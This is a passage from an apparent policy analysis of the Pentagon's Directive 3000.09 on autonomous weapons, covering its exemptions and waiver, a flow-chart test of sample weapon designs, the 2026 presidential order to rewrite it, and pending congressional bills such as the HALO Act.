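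Some officials also seem to have held back because they thought the policy forbade such weapons. Allen describes how Marc Pelini, an Army colonel who helped set requirements for counter-drone weapons, said in February 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point. The policy had no such requirement, and the directive expressly exempted some of the uses he thought it prohibited. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar mistake about lethal force against people. Horowitz was still complaining in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that myths about the policy created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to building these weapons.

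The empty record may therefore partly reflect that the directive deterred people more than its text required. That weakens the critics' case, because exemptions have not swallowed a rule that officials believe is stricter than it is. But the restraint may not last, because it came partly from a misunderstanding, and the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023 largely to clear up misunderstandings.

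The idea that developers stay within the exemptions on purpose also has some support, mostly from recent drones. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is Anduril's Altius drone.

Whether this counts as evasion depends on what the developer changes. If engineers redesign a drone so that it can't attack until a person picks the target, the directive has arguably achieved its purpose without a review. If the developer changes only the description of the drone's intended use, the three officials never examine an ability that somebody could later switch on. Outsiders can't tell how often either happens without seeing the records of exemption decisions.

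The waiver explanation has the least support. It fits the wording of the 2019 statement, since a weapon was not "required" to undergo a review that the Deputy Secretary had waived, but the answer would have been misleading if the spokesperson knew of such a case. It fits the 2022 statements less well, because a service that wanted a waiver would have had to conclude that its weapon needed the review and then approach the officials who conduct it. That is hard to reconcile with Allen's remark that nobody had even tried.

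### Nine designs and one flow chart

A good way to test how far the Department of Defense directive reaches is to apply its flow chart to some plausible weapons. Even a complete record of past reviews would not show this. A weapon skips the senior review if the answer to any of the chart's four questions is yes. Question 1 covers earlier approvals and purely semi-autonomous use, question 2 the supervised defense of people, question 3 the supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles, and question 4 non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

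The table assumes that none of the nine designs has an earlier approval or a waiver, and that the department intends to use each one only as described.

| Design | Senior review? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile, launched at a ship the operator picked | No (question 1) | The target is one "selected by an operator" |
| Drone that hunts any tank of one model | Yes | A "particular model of tank" is not a specific target group |
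| The same drone, with an operator choosing each tank | No (question 1) | It engages only "individual targets" that a person selected |
| The same drone, able to work either way | Yes | The review covers weapons with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes" |
| Supervised ship gun that fires at incoming missiles | No (question 2) | It intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a crewed platform |
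| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel targets" |
| Unsupervised gun that fires at drones attacking a base | Yes | The exemption for base defense requires an "operator-supervised" weapon, and bullets are kinetic |
| Supervised interceptors that protect a drone boat from attacking drones | No (question 3) | They are "defending" an uncrewed vessel |
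| Autonomous jammer that blocks drones' radio links | Probably not (question 4) | It uses only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force" |

Four of the nine weapons need the review, so the exemptions as written don't swallow the whole rule. Whether a weapon needs review depends mainly on whether a machine picks the target and, if it does, on whether a person can stop the weapon, whether it attacks or defends, and whether it aims at people. The requirement doesn't track how deadly the weapon is. The missile needs no signatures even though it could kill a ship's entire crew, while the unsupervised gun needs three even though it shoots at drones with nobody in them.

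Breaking Defense reads the 2023 text as allowing a remote launcher that defends a base to keep firing after its network fails, even with nobody on site to stop it. That reading seems doubtful, because a launcher that the department meant to keep firing unsupervised would be much like the unsupervised gun.

Each of the four reviewed designs could become exempt if the Army gave an operator a bigger role. The tank-hunting drone could wait for a person to choose each target, and the drone with two modes could lose its autonomous one. A soldier could select each person before the base's gun fired, and could supervise the anti-drone gun. These changes add delay and usually require a communications link. If the Army expects heavy jamming, it may not want to accept these drawbacks for the tank-hunting drone, and would then have to take it to the reviewers.

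The exemptions therefore still leave some plausible weapons subject to review. Horowitz discusses a future version of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that a commander sends out to find and shoot down enemy bombers without further approval. None of the exemptions would fit, because "enemy bombers" is a class of target and the aircraft would be attacking. He also describes an air-to-air missile that looks for a target with image-recognition software after launch and cannot be recalled. It would need the review unless the pilot had selected a particular aircraft or flight before firing. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as a program that could eventually become fully autonomous. If the jet skis chose and attacked their own targets, they would need senior approval too.

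### The defenders' reply

Allen and Horowitz argue that the exemptions mostly cover weapons that militaries already know well. Allen says dozens of countries use missile defenses and cyber weapons with autonomous functions, and these uses are broadly accepted. Horowitz writes that weapons protecting bases and ships have existed for decades, and that the Navy recently used Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. In his view, the existing reviews are enough to make these weapons and non-lethal ones safe. The senior review is for weapons that "might otherwise raise eyebrows" or that operators would hesitate to use.

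Scharre puts more weight on how the 2023 text closed gaps. It clarified that an autonomous mode can bring a weapon into the review, and it directed the Pentagon to add what amounts to a checkbox for programs during acquisition. Scharre expects the checkbox to help stop weapons that need the review from slipping "through the cracks", though that depends on whether the Pentagon has issued the guidance.

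The argument from long use is persuasive for a gun like Phalanx. It is weaker for Patriot, which has also been in service for a long time but killed three friendly aircrew in 2003. It doesn't really apply to the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, because that exemption covers weapons with no comparable record. Horowitz omits it from his list of the directive's exemptions.

The claim that existing reviews are enough is also less convincing now than when Horowitz made it in May 2025. That month, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to 46 people. The department's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive's wording is softer too. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the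 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch objects to this change, and Scharre agrees that the new requirement is weaker.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. If so, exempt weapons would have lost the most important rule that still applied to them. But the Congressional Research Service in April and the Arms Control Association in July described the requirement as part of the directive. The memo may show that the Pentagon's leadership cares less about the requirement, but it doesn't appear to have repealed it.

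Allen and Horowitz also disagree about how demanding the senior review is. Allen calls it "incredibly rigorous", counts 11 additional requirements in the 2012 version, and suggests the strongest proof of its rigor may be that nobody had tried to pass it. Horowitz calls the current review "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist".

Allen's proof isn't convincing, because his own article gives another reason why nobody had tried, which is that officials misunderstood the policy. If the review only repeats what every weapon must show anyway, as Horowitz describes it, an exemption reduces safety very little, but it is then unclear why other weapons need the review. The best answer is probably that the review makes three senior people outside the program look at the evidence and take responsibility for the decision, which doesn't happen when a weapon is exempt.

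### Which claims survive

Overall, the exemptions are not too wide, because the weapons that worry people most, such as drones that hunt for tanks or people on their own, plainly need the review. But the criticism is right about two exemptions. The one for defending uncrewed vehicles has no limit on time or distance, so Kallenborn is right that it depends on a reasonable reading of one word. The one for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the department intends, which makes it easy to apply honestly but hard for outsiders to check.

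The complaint about the waiver is fair as a criticism of its wording, which lets one official lift the review for any weapon at another's request, with no time limit. There is no evidence that this has happened. Since December 2025, waivers have also required notice to Congress, so a waiver would be harder to hide from legislators than a doubtful exemption.

The claim that the Pentagon reviews almost nothing was very probably true until 2022, but nobody outside the government can say whether it still is. Even if it is, the low number of reviews wouldn't prove that the exemptions caused it. The nine designs can't settle whether they did either, because they show which weapons the text covers, not how many of each the military buys.

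Suppose the services propose 100 new weapons, of which 97 are missiles and drones whose targets an operator selects, two are supervised guns for ships, and one is a drone that hunts tanks by itself. The directive would require senior review for 1% of them, as its drafters intended. If 40 of the next 100 proposals were drones that hunt by themselves, it would require review for at least 40%. But if the services described 39 of those 40 as semi-autonomous without changing how soldiers would use them, the share would fall back to about 1%, and the critics would be right that the exemptions swallow the rule.

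From outside, the first and last of these cases look the same. To tell them apart, Congress would need to know how many weapons the services have declared exempt, under which paragraph and for what intended use. The yearly report doesn't include this information, but the Pentagon could supply it from the exemption records the directive calls for, if programs are keeping them.

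## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the bills in Congress

The exemptions and the waiver could change if the Pentagon rewrites its directive, as President Trump ordered it to do in June 2026, or if Congress puts rules for autonomous weapons into law. Several senators introduced detailed bills that month, and two of the bills would treat exempt weapons very differently from how the 2023 directive treats them.

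### What the order requires

The order is a single sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5. Section 3(a) gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, to "issue an update" to Directive 3000.09, and requires a yearly review of the directive to account for advances in AI. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI.

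The memorandum doesn't mention the exemptions, the officials who approve weapons or the waiver for urgent military need. Its general policy could support either loosening or tightening these rules. It directs national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who sees the senior review as such a barrier could cite this as a reason to widen the exemptions. But it also requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. An unsupervised jammer on a drone beyond radio range is probably exempt today, but it would be hard to call controllable.

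The president's memorandum contains a waiver for contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new AI policy, but they may set up a process for exceptions. Each exception can last at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The directive's waiver for weapons has no time limit, so whoever rewrites the directive could borrow one from the memorandum.

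The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. That is possible, but the order doesn't require it. The annual reviews may matter more in the long run. The 2012 directive lasted ten years with only administrative changes, but if the exemptions changed every year or two, a weapon that took three years to build might be exempt when formal development began and then need the senior review before fielding.

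### No new version by December

News and web searches on December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, found no reissued directive, so there are no new exemptions, approvers or waiver rules to compare with the 2023 text. Vincent didn't mention a new version either in a December 2 report on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, although the directive will govern many of the weapons the command is meant to promote.

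The Pentagon seems more likely to have delayed the update than to have issued it in secret. It released the 2023 text to the public, and the law requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. An unpublished update is still possible, because the memorandum doesn't require publication and separately calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues. Outside groups can do little about a delay, because the memorandum states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

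### The reasons for speed, and Gallego's letter

The administration justifies moving quickly by arguing that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier governments slowed the military's use of AI while competitors kept building autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that annual reviews will help policy keep up with the most advanced AI.

These arguments concern military AI in general, and neither document names a weapon that the senior review delayed. There were probably none to name before 2023, since apparently no weapon had gone through the review by then. There is better evidence that officials held back because they wrongly believed the directive banned certain weapons. Clearer wording would help with that without widening the exemptions.

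A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Gallego doubted that the "compressed" schedule left time to analyze how the changes might endanger American troops. He sent more than half a dozen questions and wanted answers by June 26. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization, had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. He also asked how the new directive would guard against harm from weapons that act on AI-generated targeting recommendations. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

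Gallego had no draft to criticize, so he used the letter to warn about what a bad rewrite could do. His most useful point is that a country hosting American forces might restrict the use of its bases or airspace if an autonomous weapon killed civilians or soldiers there. He added that an enemy might therefore try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. These risks apply to exempt weapons as much as to reviewed ones. The Patriot battery that killed a British crew in 2003 was a defensive weapon of the kind that the directive now exempts.

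### Why Congress became interested

Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let its models power fully autonomous weapons raised the question of who should set the limits. The Pentagon can avoid a company's contract terms by switching to another supplier, and the Secretary can rewrite Pentagon policy. This gave legislators a reason to consider a law, and Trump's order then gave them a deadline.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as a "relatively obscure" document that had become central to the debate, and also mentions the military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. The article reports that the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI. That is broadly true of AI outside weapons, but the 2023 text sets specific testing requirements for AI in weapons.

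### The Senate committee's defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense policy bill, S. 4784, on June 10. Its provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also sets conditions on the weapons.

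The draft would write the 2023 directive's review process into law. The Association's account doesn't mention the exemptions or the waiver, whose effect would depend on the final text. If the law copied the four exemptions, the Pentagon could no longer widen them by itself, and it could add the missing distance limit to the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles only as a matter of policy. If the law left out the waiver, the Deputy Secretary could still waive the directive's requirements but not the law's, so the waiver would be nearly useless.

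The Pentagon might also not have to notify Congress of a waiver issued under the new law itself, unless that law required it. The existing duty to notify Congress covers waivers issued under Directive 3000.09 or a successor directive.

The draft would also make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to stop an engagement, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which is close to what Gubrud proposed in 2015. If these rules applied to every weapon that the directive now exempts, some would be hard to bring into compliance. Operators can't regain manual control of a missile that has lost its data link or a jammer that is out of radio range.

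The Pentagon's shrinking operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. These records could be especially helpful for exempt weapons, because a pattern of near misses might show that a supervised gun is less safe than the people who exempted it assumed. The repository would be less useful to legislators if only the Pentagon could see it.

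### Mission planning in the House

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800, on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House proposal to extend the autonomous weapons policy to mission planning would most affect software such as Maven, which arguably falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon.

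A wider scope wouldn't necessarily send more systems to the three officials. Suppose planning software recommends 20 targets and an officer selects 12. Even if the directive covered the software, it would treat this as semi-autonomous use, which is exempt from the senior review. But the software would take on the duties that exempt weapons already have, such as realistic testing. CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system would go further, because software that chose targets and ordered strikes without an operator could then need the review.

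### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, in the Senate on June 8. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend, prioritize or engage targets. It keeps the directive's two senior approvals, with the same three officials at each stage, and has four exemptions that closely resemble the directive's. But several changes in wording would matter if the bill became law.

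The biggest difference between the directive and the HALO Act concerns semi-autonomous weapons. The directive exempts them if the department doesn't intend them to work autonomously, whereas the HALO Act exempts them only if they lack the "capability" to do so. A drone that has a locked function for choosing its own targets is exempt today but would need the review under the bill. The bill's test answers the objection that outsiders can't check intentions, but it could also cover the many homing missiles that are capable of hitting a ship that no person selected.

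The bill may go further than Schiff intended. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, while the directive uses "select and engage". A fire-and-forget missile engages its target without further involvement, so read literally, the bill would exempt almost no homing missile that uses AI. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the bill's next sentence uses "select and engage" and its definition of semi-autonomous weapons allows them to identify possible targets. But if the bill became law, lawyers would have to apply the text as written.

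The bill narrows the exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms. They would need the review if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and officials would have to certify that the weapons can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. This addresses one of the main lessons of Patriot, that the danger depends on what else is in the sky. But the change doesn't apply to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, so a supervised gun in a busy harbor would need the review if it protected a crewed patrol boat but not a drone boat.

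A separate clause exempts some fast defensive weapons from most of the bill. It applies when a person has too little time to authorize each engagement and death or serious injury isn't reasonably foreseeable. It covers systems used exclusively against incoming munitions, which would include a Phalanx that fires only at missiles but not a Patriot that also engages aircraft. The clause also lists "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defenses against drones, but the wording seems to exempt the drones themselves.

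The bill has no waiver. In the earlier example of a commander who urgently needs drones to hunt missile trucks, all three officials would still have to approve the drones. Even approval might not be enough, because the bill revives the 2012 rule on lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons. A drone that lost its link could not select and engage targets that an operator hadn't already selected. The truck-hunting drone exists because jamming cuts those links, so this rule could defeat its purpose. However, the rule mentions "specific types of targets", and the Army might argue that an operator who selected a type of truck before launch had satisfied it.

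Under the bill, mines, cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms would remain outside the review. However, the exclusions don't apply to the bill's section on testing, so a torpedo-launching mine that used AI would have to undergo realistic tests, which the directive doesn't require.

Congress would get reports every six months on significant uses of military AI, including incidents that killed civilians, and on any fielded weapon that the department couldn't certify as compliant. The reports wouldn't have to list exempt weapons. The Secretary would have to review weapons already in use and stop using any that failed the bill's design, testing or prohibited-use rules. The Secretary would then send Congress a plan that included any justification for "continued use" of a weapon that failed, even though the bill would require the department to stop using it.

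### A ban with exceptions

In the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposes to forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, whereas the directive permits those that pass a review.

Three of the bill's exceptions use nearly the same words as the directive: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defense of occupied bases and crewed platforms, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The bill replaces the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles with a much narrower one for intercepting surface-to-air missiles. It would also clarify supervised defense by defining "local defense" as protecting a defined area or a valuable asset for a defined period, and by expressly including military aircraft, with or without a pilot, in the term "materiel target."

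This bill copies the directive's exception for non-lethal force, which refers to the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons. That policy doesn't apply to jammers, so on a strict reading an autonomous jammer would be illegal under the bill, whereas the directive would at most require the senior review. The bill also doesn't exclude mines. A sea mine arguably meets its definition of an autonomous weapon, so the Navy might lose a weapon it has used for generations.

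Weapons within the exceptions would face more scrutiny than they do now. One senior official, at least at the level of an under secretary or the Vice Chairman, would have to approve supervised autonomous weapons and software that recommends lethal targets before forces used them in operations. These systems currently need no such approval, while weapons subject to the senior review need three.

The Secretary would also have to send the defense committees a written certification at least 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon. It would identify the exception the department was relying on, the intended mission and type of target, and the limits on time and area, and it would summarize the tests and the legal review. Congress would need almost exactly this information to judge whether the exemptions let most weapons avoid the senior review. But because the duty would cover semi-autonomous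 weapons, the committees would hear about every new homing missile as well as the doubtful cases, and they might find it hard to pick out the weapons that deserve attention.

The bill also requires the certification too early. It lets the department develop an excepted weapon only if the Secretary certifies that realistic operational tests are complete, but engineers can't finish testing a weapon they haven't yet developed. Congress would need to require test plans before development and test results before fielding, as the directive does.

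No official could waive the ban. To field a weapon outside the exceptions, the Secretary would have to ask Congress and explain, among other things, why a semi-autonomous weapon couldn't do the job. The department could field the weapon only after Congress passed a joint resolution naming it and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. To use the bill's fast procedure, a member would have to introduce the resolution within 30 days of the request. The committee could then hold it for up to 20 days, so the resolution could take 50 days to reach the floor. The bill would limit Senate debate to 10 hours but sets no similar limit for the House.

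### Six weapons under three sets of rules

The table applies the directive and the two standalone bills to weapons from earlier examples. It assumes that each weapon uses AI, because the HALO Act covers only weapons that do. It also assumes that the bill's definition of an autonomous weapon means "select and engage".

| Weapon | 2023 directive | HALO Act | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised drone that hunts missile trucks | Senior review, or a waiver | Senior review, no waiver, and limits if it loses its link | Banned unless Congress approves it |
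| Drone that waits for an operator but has a locked autonomous function | Exempt | Senior review | Allowed with a certification |
| Supervised gun that protects a base in a city from drones | Exempt | Probably senior review | Allowed with one official's approval and a certification |
| Supervised gun that protects a drone boat from speedboats | Exempt | Exempt | Banned unless Congress approves it |
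| Autonomous jammer on a headquarters roof | Probably exempt | Exempt | Probably allowed, but banned on a strict reading |
| Mine that launches a torpedo | Outside the directive | No review, but tests required | Apparently banned unless Congress approves it |

The HALO Act would most affect drones with hidden or locked abilities, while Gillibrand's bill would most affect weapons that protect other machines. Neither would do much about an operator who approves whatever the software recommends, because both bills still treat a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selects its targets.

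### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, addresses this last problem more directly. It proposes a five-second window for a human decision, with an exclusion for time-critical defense. The group isn't opposed to the rewrite. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, its statement on NSPM-11, welcomed the memorandum.

The exclusion is necessary because a mandatory pause could use up all the time a gun like Phalanx has to hit an incoming missile.

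Five seconds is better than no minimum, but still very short for attacks on targets that an operator selects from a screen. An officer who spent five seconds on each recommendation could approve 720 targets in an hour. Five seconds is enough time to notice that a "missile launcher" is obviously a bus, but not to check whether the intelligence behind the recommendation is a day old. A fixed minimum is at least easy to test and enforce, unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment", but officers and engineers might come to treat five seconds as sufficient.

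### Objections to the bills

People who worry about delay have good grounds to object to Gillibrand's 30-day certification. It must summarize completed tests, so the department can't send it until testing ends. If tests took 60 days, even a semi-autonomous drone couldn't reach troops until day 90. The bill allows a separate report to Congress to be late in extraordinary circumstances, but not this certification. The ban on developing autonomous weapons could also stop a laboratory from building a prototype to test whether an idea is safe. The directive allows such prototypes without senior approval.

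The HALO Act has a similar problem with its "designated commander", who must exercise ultimate control over the use of force. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the weapon's chain of command, who might be a four-star general with hundreds of weapons to oversee. Hegseth would probably resist all of these rules. He wrote in a September 2026 memo on defenses against drones that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Vincent reports.

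People who want tighter limits have reason to dislike the Senate committee's bill. It would write into law a review that can approve weapons that seek out and attack people, and perhaps also exemptions that critics consider too broad. It would bar AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

These objections reflect a disagreement about how easy the rule should be to change. The Pentagon can correct a bad definition in its directive within months, while a mistake in a statute, such as the HALO Act's "or", might survive for years. But the Secretary can also widen an exemption quickly. A sensible compromise would be to put the approvals, a time limit on waivers and a yearly list of exempt weapons into law, and leave the technical definitions to the directive. Congress could then see from the list whether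 a change in the definitions had sharply increased the number of exempt weapons.

### Where the bills stood in December

None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. The annual defense bill has the best chance, because Congress passes one every year. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions on October 6, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists committee and floor action on H.R. 8800 but no final text.

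It is unclear whether negotiators had agreed on a final text by December or whether the autonomous weapons provisions had survived. Negotiations running into December would not be unusual, since Trump signed the previous year's act on December 18. Legislators have some leverage because the Pentagon needs them to authorize its new Autonomous Warfare Command.

The HALO Act went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it, and there is no sign that it or Gillibrand's bill has advanced as a standalone bill. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
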